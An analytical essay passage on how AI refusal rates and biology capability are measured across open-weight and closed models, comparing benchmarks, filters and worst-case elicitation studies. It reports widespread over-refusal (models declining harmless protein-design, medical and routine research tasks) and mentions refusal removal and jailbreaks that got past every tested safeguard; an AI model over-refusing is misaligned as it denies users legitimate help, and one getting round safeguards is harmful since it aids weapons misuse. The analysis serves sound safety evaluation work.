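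Criminal cases suggest that *s* is low. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) covers the charges over a car bombing at the Red Fort in Delhi. Indian investigators allege that one of the accused, an engineer for an offshoot of al-Qaeda, used ChatGPT to research explosive devices, and they describe his approach as "almost laboratory-grade". If the allegation is true, a very patient man with technical skill used one of the world's best-known hosted chatbots.

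Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical assistance, involving at least 11 different tools, but the article doesn't say how many of those tools were altered models. Such lists probably overrepresent hosted services, because those keep records.

Casper and colleagues report, however, that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so *s* appears to be high for that crime. The parallel with biology is loose, because those offenders can judge the output themselves, whereas an amateur can't easily tell a good answer about virology from a bad one. The case still shows that many people will switch to altered models when ordinary ones don't give them what they want.

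The low figure from the criminal cases may be unreliable, because a plotter has no need of an altered model if a hosted chatbot will help with a well-worded request. As hosted services get better at refusing, people have more reason to look for a version without refusals, so *s* should rise. It should also rise with time after any release, because nobody has an altered copy on the first day, and in later years more copies circulate and the hardware gets cheaper, while the weights stay public.

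### People who could do the biology

An average *s* across all misusers may be the wrong number anyway. Most people who have tried to use biological toxins have done it badly. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. Most such people would have failed whether or not a model refused to help them.

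Suppose that 95 of every 100 misusers are unskilled, and only 5% of them have an altered copy. The other five could carry out serious laboratory work, and 60% of them have one. The share of all 100 with an altered copy, *s*, is then about 0.08, well below 0.22, so Model X looks worse and the refusal ranking seems right. But among the five who could do real damage, *s* is 0.6, and Model Y gives more than twice as much expected help as Model X (0.43 against 0.19). The refusal ranking is therefore wrong for the five skilled misusers, even though it is right for the rest.

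It is a reasonable guess that capable people are more likely to have altered copies. Looking for an altered model adds little work to a project that takes months, and a careful planner has good reason to avoid a service that keeps records. But someone skilled in a laboratory may not be skilled with AI models, and the accused engineer in Delhi apparently saw no need for an altered one.

A few capable people would be enough to create a significant risk. In the discussion of the LessWrong essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, its author doubts that such people are rare enough to rule out "a small number of slightly competent attempts". The author estimates that open-weight models above a certain capability level would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points, and puts COVID's death toll at around 30 million.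 Together, these estimates imply over 30,000 additional expected deaths a year. The 0.1 figure is a personal judgement and could easily be ten times too high or too low.

Adler says the danger might be smaller than it looks because few people want to cause harm with biological weapons, and because laboratory materials may be harder to get than knowledge. If fewer people want to cause harm, the risk from X and Y falls by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. A shortage of materials would probably stop unskilled people first. More of the remaining risk would then come from people with training and contacts, who are also the most likely to get a model that doesn't refuse.

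## What refusal tests measure

Two groups tested Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on risky biology questions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found that it refused 95% of the riskiest ones, while *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) found that it refused fewer than 30%. Neither group had altered the model, so refusal removal can't explain the difference. If models were ranked by refusals, Kimi K2.6 would be near the top in *RefusalBench* and in the lower half in *BioTIER*.

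### Caution or blanket refusal

RefusalBench has 141 prompts about computational protein design, in 47 sets of three. The prompts in a set ask for the same kind of work and differ mainly in the protein. One uses a harmless human protein, another uses a protein from a microbe that calls for special care, and the third uses a toxin or a protein from the most tightly controlled organisms. In May 2026 Weidener and colleagues sent each prompt five times to 19 models.

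Across all prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. But Kimi K2.6 also refused 91.5% of the prompts about harmless human proteins, so it barely distinguished risky requests from harmless ones. If the test had contained only risky prompts, Kimi K2.6 would have looked like one of the most careful models tested.

A simple statistic called Youden's J corrects for this:

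J = (refusal rate on prompts the model should refuse) − (refusal rate on harmless prompts)

A model scores 1 if it refuses every dangerous prompt and no harmless ones, 0 if it refuses both kinds equally often, and below 0 if it refuses harmless prompts more often than dangerous ones.

Suppose two hypothetical models are each tested on 100 dangerous prompts and 100 harmless ones. Model P refuses 95 of the dangerous prompts and 90 of the harmless ones, so its J is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Model Q refuses 70 of the dangerous prompts and 5 of the harmless ones, so its J is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. P refuses far more prompts overall (92.5% against 37.5%), but Q is much better at distinguishing dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

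On RefusalBench, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest Youden's J. It refused 82% of the riskiest prompts and 3% of the harmless ones, for a J of 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 ranked first by refusal rate but had a J of 0.038.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that the previous version had usually answered, and 21 of them were harmless. Both versions refused all of the riskiest prompts, so the extra refusals added no protection there. The overall refusal rate rose from 75% to 91%, which would count as an improvement in a refusal ranking, but J fell from 0.667 to 0.234.

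Clark reported no harmless questions alongside the 24 in the figures he gave Congress, so nobody can tell how far the Claude models' 13 and 12 refusals reflected judgement rather than a general habit of declining.

Youden's J doesn't measure danger either. It gives equal weight to answering a dangerous prompt and refusing a harmless one, but someone who worried only about weapons would still prefer Model P, which answers five dangerous prompts in 100, to Model Q, which answers 30. Dangerous questions are rare, though. If they made up 100 of every 100,000, P would refuse 95 of them along with about 89,900 harmless questions, and Q would refuse 70 along with about 5,000. It is a matter of judgement, which the formula can't settle, whether stopping 25 more dangerous questions is worth refusing some 85,000 more harmless ones.

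The score also depends on which prompts a model should refuse. Even the riskiest of the 141 prompts describe plausible research, so answering one isn't clearly a mistake. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 more prompts with an explicitly harmful aim and no legitimate purpose. Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model from NVIDIA, refused 7% of the riskiest prompts in the main set but 89% of the added ones. Its J is 0.06 if the riskiest main prompts are the ones it should refuse, and 0.89 if the added prompts are. Applied Scientific Intelligence's online leaderboard, *RefusalBench*, uses the added prompts as its standard. A later open-weight model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, ranks second of 22 there, although it refuses only 7% of the main prompts.

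### Does the developer's country matter?

Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between American and Asian models in how often they refused harmless prompts. This is weak evidence that no difference exists, because the study included only six Asian models and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Refusal rates differed widely among models from the same country. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused the most of any model, while DeepSeek V3.2, also Chinese, refused 0.6% of the harmless prompts.

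Some American and European open-weight models also refuse almost nothing. Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.1% of the prompts, and Mistral Large 3, from France, refused 0.4%. On the 15 explicitly harmful prompts, those two models and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. Amodei's remark that a DeepSeek model had few blocks was fair, but this is probably not peculiar to Chinese models.

### The choice of prompts and graders

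SecureBio's BioTIER is a larger test, with 542 prompts that fifteen specialists wrote by hand. They judged that a model serving the general public should refuse 398 of the prompts and answer the other 144, some of which come close to dangerous subjects without being harmful. Marshall and colleagues ran the test ten times on each of 52 models.

Refusal rates on the 398 dangerous prompts ran from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among the open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused the most, at 47.1%, and GLM-5.2 refused 33.4%. Every open-weight model therefore answered more than half of the prompts that SecureBio thought a model should refuse.

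Over-refusal was much rarer in BioTIER than in RefusalBench. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, and the lowest rate was 76%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The likely reason is that BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly shorter and more conceptual, while RefusalBench's are design tasks. A model may explain how something works but decline to design it. Over-refusal may therefore be a serious problem on RefusalBench's prompts and a minor one on BioTIER's.

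An average refusal rate can also hide a whole topic on which a model refuses nothing. Marshall and colleagues found one topic, which they don't name for safety reasons, on which most of the 52 models answered every prompt. It accounted for 42% to 45% of the answers that the four strictest Claude models gave when they should have refused. A refusal rate of 95% would do little to stop someone who wanted help with that topic.

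In November 2026 the American developer Reflection AI ran the same prompts on 13 open-weight models, including its own new one, Beam. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the dangerous prompts, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. The other ten, some Chinese and some American, refused 35.9% or less. The best open-weight models therefore now refuse more than half of the dangerous prompts.

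But gpt-oss-120b had a refusal rate of 47.1% in SecureBio's run, and its weights had not changed. Both runs used a jury of three AI models to decide which replies were refusals, but the juries were different, and Reflection AI's included gpt-oss-120b itself. The two groups may also have run the model differently. Its refusal rate was 14 percentage points higher in Reflection AI's run, which is slightly more than its lead over GLM-5.2 in SecureBio's results. A difference of that size between two models from different reports is therefore little evidence that one refuses more than the other.

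### Warnings, half-answers and stated purposes

Many replies fall between a refusal and an answer. For its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, including two altered ones, and graded nearly 2,500 replies to requests for help with terrorism. It counted 57% as full refusals and another 15% as hedged compliance, where the model gives a warning and then the requested content. A scorer who read only the opening lines could have counted both groups as refusals and reported a refusal rate of 72%.

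The two altered models lower the overall share of full refusals because they refused almost nothing. If every model received the same number of requests, leaving those two out would raise the share to about 61%. The requests were about terrorism in general, so the figures may not apply to biology.

BioTIER's graders count a reply as an answer if it contains what the user asked for, regardless of any warnings, and as a refusal if it offers only general background. This rule is sensible, but it allows only two categories. Weidener and colleagues used a five-level scale and found that many replies fell in between. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of their riskiest prompts but partly helped with another 64%. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of those prompts and partly helped with at least a tenth.

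It is hard to know how worrying the partial answers are because Weidener and colleagues didn't grade their content. They say a partial answer could be anything from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a pointer towards harmless material. Only about a third of the partial answers from those nine models included a safety reason for not answering fully.

Whether a model refuses a request can depend more on the stated purpose than on the content. When Tech Against Terrorism sent the same technical requests with different purposes, compliance rose from 17% when the user declared a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed a benign one. A test in which every prompt includes a harmful purpose therefore measures how a model responds to people who admit they want to do harm, while competent misusers presumably lie about it.

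Refusals also depend on the standing instructions that a host puts before every conversation. Weidener and colleagues tested four alternative sets of instructions on five models, using 36 of their prompts. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points. The other three models' rates changed by 27 to 87 points, mostly because one set told the model to decline anything risky. A careful host can evidently make a permissive model much stricter, but someone running a private copy has no reason to do so.

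### Comparing a hosted service with a file

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains the most official comparison of this kind. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones, and its replies contained more of the requested details. Publicly known jailbreaks didn't help much and often made its replies less detailed.

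According to the end of the appendix, CAISI downloaded the weights of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. It tested the American models, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5, through their hosted services, with the filters that ordinary customers get. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from those filters, which no one could have downloaded.

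This was a reasonable choice for some purposes, since a person deciding between a private copy of GLM-5.2 and a Claude account would face these two set-ups. But the comparison can't show that American developers train their models to refuse more. It also included no American open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b, which would have been the natural comparison for GLM-5.2.

CAISI graded answers in its biology test on "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a confident, detailed wrong answer counts fully against a model. It calls the results a lower bound because it measured only how easily someone could misuse the models through prompting and didn't test copies with their refusals removed.

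*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks blocked by a provider's filter from tasks the model itself refused. When GPT-5.5 received routine biology tasks, the filter blocked 40% and the model declined 4%. The model never saw the blocked tasks, so without the filter its refusal rate could have been anywhere from 4% to 44%. These figures are for legitimate research tasks, but they show that a hosted service's refusal rate can be a poor guide to how often the model would refuse without the filter.

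A filter can also make an open-weight model look stricter than it is. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 once through Moonshot's own service and once by running the published weights on another company's machines. The prompts came from a general safety test and weren't mainly about biology.

| How Agarwal ran Kimi K3 | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Youden's J |
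|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service, with its filter | 98% | 70% | 0.28 |
| Published weights on another host, no filter | 86.5% | 4% | 0.825 |

Kimi K3 appears to refuse almost indiscriminately on Moonshot's service, but its refusals seem well judged when the weights are run alone. Agarwal attributes the difference to Moonshot's filter, because most of the harmless prompts sent to the service returned an empty reply. The filter is probably the cause, but the two set-ups also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering. The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful, because Agarwal worked alone and the refusal figures in the audit's appendix don't match those in its text.

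The audit suggests that a filter may explain Kimi K2.6's odd results. Weidener and colleagues used the model through a hosted service, which may have blocked many of their prompts before the model received them. In Reflection AI's run, Kimi K2.6 answered at least 97.7% of BioTIER's harmless prompts, compared with 8.5% of RefusalBench's. The choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but nobody seems to have checked whether a filter was responsible.

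A high refusal rate on a general safety test doesn't mean a model will refuse dangerous biology prompts, either. Run from its weights, Kimi K3 refused 86.5% of Agarwal's unsafe prompts, but in Reflection AI's run it refused at most 35.9% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER.

### Refusal rates that change within weeks

Marshall and colleagues retested four leading closed models on 2 July 2026 with the same prompts and grading. Three had changed a great deal since May.

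| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Dangerous prompts refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

In May, Gemini refused the least of the four models. By July, it refused more often than both Grok and GPT-5.5. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes Gemini's rise as almost 30%, meaning percentage points. Relative to its May rate, the increase was over 60%.

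The models had kept the same names, and the most likely explanation is that the companies had adjusted the protections around them. A filter on Google's service produced none of Gemini's refusals in May but nearly all of them in July. Gemini still answered harmless prompts about as often as before, so in this case stricter protection didn't inconvenience users much.

A refusal rate measured on the weights of GLM-5.2 in July should still hold for an unmodified copy in December, allowing for differences in grading and settings. A rate measured on a hosted service may be out of date within weeks, so a ranking that mixes the two can become wrong even if no new model comes out.

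### Refusals during longer tasks

Most refusal tests consist of one question and one graded reply. Biologists increasingly use models as agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as data-analysis software. A model can refuse at any of those steps, or fail to recognise that the steps together make up a harmful task.

Wintermute and colleagues wrote 107 tasks for agents, adapting 61 routine tasks from published research and inventing 46 that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard in the attached data. They tested 16 configurations, each combining a model with a program for running it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on those with concealed hazards.

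Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, so its Youden's J would be negative. The two refusal rates also had a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the wording of requests triggered most refusals. Alarming terms are common in published research on viruses, but the researchers had written the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious ones.

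That makes the test hard by design, and not all the routine tasks were perfectly safe, so some refusals may have been defensible. But refusals do seem to hinder researchers. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, who worked on the test, says of using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration".

Models sometimes recognise a concealed purpose. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task whose description hid its harmful aim, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. On another task, programming a laboratory robot, only GPT-5.4 ever refused, and it did so rarely. The refusal rate for one of these models could therefore be anywhere between zero and 100%, depending on which task the tester chose.

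All 16 of Wintermute and colleagues' configurations used closed models on hosted services, and filters accounted for most of the refusals. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an open-weight agent would behave on a private machine. CAISI's hacking tests suggest that a model that refuses harmful single questions may still do harmful work as an agent. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten agent tasks that involved building attacks, which is the kind of work that would help a misuser most.

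### Gaps that hold up

Refusal rankings have some value for unmodified models, although refusal rates can be misleading in many ways. Eight models appear in both RefusalBench and BioTIER, and comparing their results shows which differences remain when the prompts, graders and scoring rules change.

| Model | Weights | Riskiest RefusalBench prompts refused | Dangerous BioTIER prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
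| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 100% | 96% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 95% | Under 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 88% | 67% in May |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 82% | 80% in May |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 17% | 46% in May |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open | 1% | 9–10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 0.4% | Under 30% |

The Claude models rank at the top on both tests, and Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B rank in the lower part on both. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 swap places, which can easily happen when two models have similar rates. Only Kimi K2.6 moves from one end of the ranking to the other. A gap of 80 or 90 percentage points between two models is very unlikely to come from the choice of prompts or graders, but a gap of 10 or 15 points could easily disappear in another test. Kimi K2.6's change in rank is a reason to check how the testers accessed the model, even when the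 gap is large.

By this standard, the main claim about DeepSeek holds up. DeepSeek R1 refused none of RefusalBench's riskiest prompts and the Claude models refused all of them, a difference in the same direction as Clark's figures. CAISI, SaferAI and SecureBio all found that GLM-5.2 refuses less than the leading closed models, so that claim holds up too. These differences are in what people get by default, including the effects of any filters each company runs. It is much less certain how much of the difference comes from the weights.

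Marshall and colleagues also calculated how many of the 398 dangerous prompts a person could get answered by trying several models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone usually answered 379 of them, and a combination of six models raised the total only to 388. Stricter refusals in any of the other models would have barely changed that total.

BioTIER doesn't grade the quality of answers, so an answer it counts may be wrong or useless. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the share of dangerous prompts that a model answers as an upper bound on the information people could get from it by default. CAISI calls its own results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse a model, because people can remove refusals. The two descriptions are compatible because a model that answers 65% of dangerous questions may give correct and useful answers to far fewer, but may answer nearly all of them once someone has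 removed its refusals.

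## How biological capability is measured when models refuse

BioTIER records whether a model answers a dangerous prompt, without checking whether the answer is right. Tests of biological capability do check the answers, but most of them score a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses often can appear incapable.

### Refusals marked as mistakes

Let *r* be the share of questions a model refuses and *a* its accuracy on the questions it answers. If a refusal earns nothing, then:

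observed score = (1 − *r*) × *a*

A model that refuses half the questions and gets 80% of the rest right scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. It ranks below a model that answers every question and gets half right, even though it may be a good deal more capable.

The obvious repair is to drop the refused questions and report *a*, which is 0.8 here. That works only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Let *b* be the accuracy it would have had on those:

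latent score = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*

Marking refusals as mistakes assumes that *b* is zero, and dropping them assumes that *b* equals *a*. If the refused questions were harder and *b* is 0.3, the latent score is 0.55, so the first method's figure (0.4) is too low and the second's (0.8) is too high. If the refused questions were easy and *b* is 0.95, the latent score is about 0.88 and both methods understate it. A tester who knows nothing about *b* can say only that the score lies between 0.4 and 0.9. The width of that range is always *r*.

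*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports scores with and without refusals for a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It scored 79.7% when refusals were marked wrong and 96.6% when they were excluded. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost nothing and scored between 94% and 96%. The treatment of refusals therefore determined whether Fable 5 ranked far below the other three models or slightly above them.

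Their figures give some idea of *b*. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, 222 by refusing and 36 by answering wrongly, and the other three models all got 215 of those 258 right. Even if the 215 included all 36 wrong answers, all three models correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 questions Fable 5 refused. The refused questions were mostly easy, so Fable 5 would probably have scored close to 96.6% if it had answered every question. This doesn't show that Fable 5 is better than GPT-5, because the 96.6% covers only the 1,051 questions Fable 5 answered, while GPT-5's 96.0% covers the full set.

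Another test asks models to diagnose rare diseases from lists of symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, and its first guess was right in 0.36% of all cases, compared with 21% to 28% for the other models. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the request, Fable 5 answered 104 of the cases it had refused and got 39% of them right on its first guess. Neither score measures how well it can diagnose rare diseases, because the 0.36% counts refusals as wrong answers and the 39% covers only those 104 cases, which may be unusually easy.

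These were medical questions put to a hosted service, which apparently blocked the rare-disease cases before the model wrote anything. A downloaded model would not have that kind of block. The same arithmetic applies to trained refusals and to questions about weapons.

### What the tests are meant to show

Evaluators avoid much of the problem by asking questions that a model has little reason to refuse. Many of the tests they use come from SecureBio.

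Knowledge tests measure whether a model knows what a specialist would know. SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on routine laboratory biology. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model has to pick every true one and no false ones, so a blind guess is right at most one time in 16. World-Class Biology (WCB) requires written answers that only a few specialists in the world could give.

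Troubleshooting tests measure whether a model can work out why an experiment went wrong and what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that exam questions don't cover this skill, which draws on knowledge people pick up in "lab meetings and hallway conversations". The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is meant to measure this knowledge and leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

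Design tasks give an agent programming tools and ask it for a result that a tester can check, such as a plan for assembling a piece of DNA. On the DNA assembly task in *ABC-Bench*, twelve human experts averaged 0.33 out of 1, partly because of programming errors. When Reflection AI ran the task on 13 open-weight models, GLM-5.2 succeeded every time and Reflection AI's own Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 attempts. But the task used only ten DNA sequences, and nobody built any of the designs, so a pass means only that a design met the rules, not that it would work in a laboratory.

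The table gives recent scores for two open-weight models and one closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Test | Human expert reference | Kimi K3 (open) | Beam (open) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT, routine laboratory biology | 33% | 59.3% | 48.5% | About 60% |
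| VCT, virology troubleshooting | 21% | 50.5% | 52.0% | About 54% |
| WCB, rare specialist knowledge | 14% | 47.9% | 37.9% | 68% |

Reflection AI tested the open-weight models and SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly on different versions of the questions, so gaps of a few points mean little. GPT-5.6 Sol has a clear lead only on WCB. GLM-5.2, which isn't in the table, scored 56.4% on the VCT, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol.

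All three models beat the human reference on every test. The experts' scores are low because the questions are hard and, on the first two tests, partly correct answers get no credit. SecureBio reports that frontier models in general have passed its human baselines and are still improving.

These scores could not have been predicted from refusal rates. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts in SecureBio's run and Beam refused 64.6% in Reflection AI's, yet the two models were 30 points apart on specialist knowledge. The refusal rates are only roughly comparable, because different juries graded the replies and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate may include the effect of OpenAI's filters.

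Beam refused only 4.9% of WCB's questions, so its WCB score is fairly easy to interpret. But because the questions are harmless, WCB doesn't directly test the subjects people worry about. An evaluator has to assume that a model good at explaining failed experiments in general would also be good at explaining a dangerous one. That is plausible, because the laboratory skills overlap so much, but the scores don't prove it.

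### Keeping knowledge and refusal apart

Another approach is to measure capability and refusal and report them separately. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) did this for 18 models, three of which it ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. It measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test whose makers had removed the most sensitive material. It measured refusals with separate sets of harmful requests.

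| Model | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Harmful biology requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning (closed) | 87.1% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (open) | 86.3% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 85.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 (open) | 84.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 71.6% | 74.0% |

The four larger models in the table score within three points of each other on knowledge, but their refusal rates range from 13% to 96%. Llama 3.1 8B, the least knowledgeable model tested, refused more often than most of the others. Shanghai AI Lab concluded that knowledge and refusal "may be independent". Across all its results, the correlation between the two works out at about 0.4, so models that knew more did refuse somewhat more often. With so few models, several from the same families, that could easily be chance.

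After separating refusal from ignorance, the laboratory combined them in a "safety score". The score averages two refusal rates with two measures of what a model gets wrong, one from WMDP and one from a test of predicting which proteins are toxic, so refusal and ignorance count equally. This is defensible for a hosted model but works badly for open weights, because someone who has the weights can remove the refusals. Llama 3.1 405B scores about 48 out of 100 and DeepSeek V3 about 29, so Llama looks much safer. If someone removes the refusals from both models without changing their knowledge, the scores fall to about 9 and 12, which puts DeepSeek V3 slightly ahead.

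The results also show that people could learn little from the knowledge test, WMDP, by then. Every model beat the human expert score of 60.5%, including Qwen 2.5 7B, which is small enough to run on a laptop and scored 73.5%. But on a test of finding the critical error in a laboratory protocol, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 8.9%, against 38.4% for human experts. DeepSeek R1-0528 and OpenAI's o4-mini were less than two points apart on WMDP, but on the protocol test o4-mini scored 45.1% and R1-0528 only 20.9%.

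Even two troubleshooting tests can give conflicting results. R1-0528 beat o4-mini by 12 points on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test of fixing laboratory procedures. It is hard to say which model was better at laboratory work without naming the test.

These biology results describe models from mid-2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's findings on five other risks, but not on biology.

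### Testing a version that doesn't refuse

The most direct way to measure a model's biological capability is to test it without its refusals. If the model is closed, only its developer can supply a version that doesn't refuse. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had turned off the biology filters around the model, which removed one source of refusals but left the refusals trained into the model itself. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also received a version with no trained refusals.

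On one sensitive design task, the version of GPT-5.6 Sol meant for release refused. The version without refusals got the highest score of any model SecureBio had tested, although SecureBio thought its solution would be inconvenient to use. If refusals had counted as failures, the two versions would have ranked last and first despite sharing the same underlying model. In a protein-design exercise with several stages, the release version was the best model SecureBio had seen on every stage it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning, so its skill at planning remains unmeasured.

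A tester who has no refusal-free version of a model can try to get around the refusals instead. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested, and that the answers it then got were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But the known jailbreaks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 often made its replies less detailed, so a score obtained with them would understate what the model could do.

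Outside testers can in principle test a refusal-free version of an open-weight model without the developer's help, but they often don't. For example, CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place when it tested the model's capabilities.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested it both as it was and after further training meant to bring out its full capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how capable the model was compared with what people already had, and how much more capable a skilled attacker could make it.

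OpenAI first compared the strengthened gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, which represented the most an attacker might get out of a closed model. gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, the two did about equally well on average. o3 had not reached OpenAI's "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. By then OpenAI was already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High", so o3 was a fairly cautious limit for gpt-oss.

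The second comparison was with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Strengthened gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three |
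| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Clearly better than the others |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open-weight models already offered. They gave this added harm more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because nobody can do much about an open-weight model after its release.

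OpenAI strengthened gpt-oss but not the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models it was compared with, apart from working around their refusals where necessary. An attacker could have strengthened those models too, so the study probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead, which supports OpenAI's conclusion about added harm. Because the other three models weren't strengthened, the study also gives no worst-case figure for them, which someone worried about the total risk would want.

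The method also depends on which other models are available, and those have changed a great deal. Kimi K3 now roughly matches GPT-5.6 Sol on the MBCT, and GLM-5.2 does so on the VCT. GPT-5.6 Sol is much newer than o3, so the best open-weight models almost certainly no longer score below o3. The open-weight baseline has risen too. A model as good as Kimi K3 would probably have looked like a large advance in August 2025, but a developer who releases one today can fairly say that it adds little. Wallace and colleagues foresaw that such small steps could add up and wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well.

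### Beam's scores and its rating

Reflection AI reported Beam's scores on WCB both with and without refusals. Beam scored 37.9% when refusals were marked wrong and 39.8% when refused questions were excluded, which moved it from eighth to sixth of the 13 open-weight models. It refused only 4.9% of the questions, so even if it had answered all of those correctly, it would have scored 42.8%, still below Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Refusals therefore hid very little of Beam's capability on this test, although its refusal rate was the second highest of the 13.

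Reflection AI didn't count refusals separately on its three multiple-choice tests. One of them, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, asks about laboratory work with viruses and other organisms that biosecurity experts think someone might use as weapons. A model trained to be careful would be more likely to refuse these questions than general biology questions. Beam came first with 61.0%, though the top five models were within one point of each other on the 100-question test. Beam refuses more dangerous prompts than most of the others, so if refusals affected the ranking, they probably lowered Beam's score relative to the others.

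Beam was eighth on the MBCT and joint third on the VCT. Its rank among the 13 ranged from first to eighth on SecureBio's four tests, and it was eleventh on two design tasks. An overall ranking would depend mostly on how each kind of test was weighted.

Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited". In its release framework, "Limited" means no material shift in the balance between attack and defence, and "no material expansion of the threat landscape relative to comparable open-weight models". The scores support that rating fairly well, since other open-weight models matched or beat Beam on nearly every test. The rating was also based partly on a small trial with human participants.

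But "Limited" describes marginal risk, so a very dangerous model could receive the same rating if equally dangerous ones were already public. The published biology scores are for Beam with its refusals in place and without extra training in biology, so the rating is also not a worst-case one of the kind OpenAI attempted. Removing the refusals would hardly change the WCB score, but it is unknown how much extra training in biology could add.

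### Why a score at release is not a ceiling

A capability score is closer to a lower bound than a maximum, because a low score can come from too little elicitation. AISI says in the appendix to its trends report that it may be underestimating what models can do, because it often can't train them further and doesn't always build special software around them.

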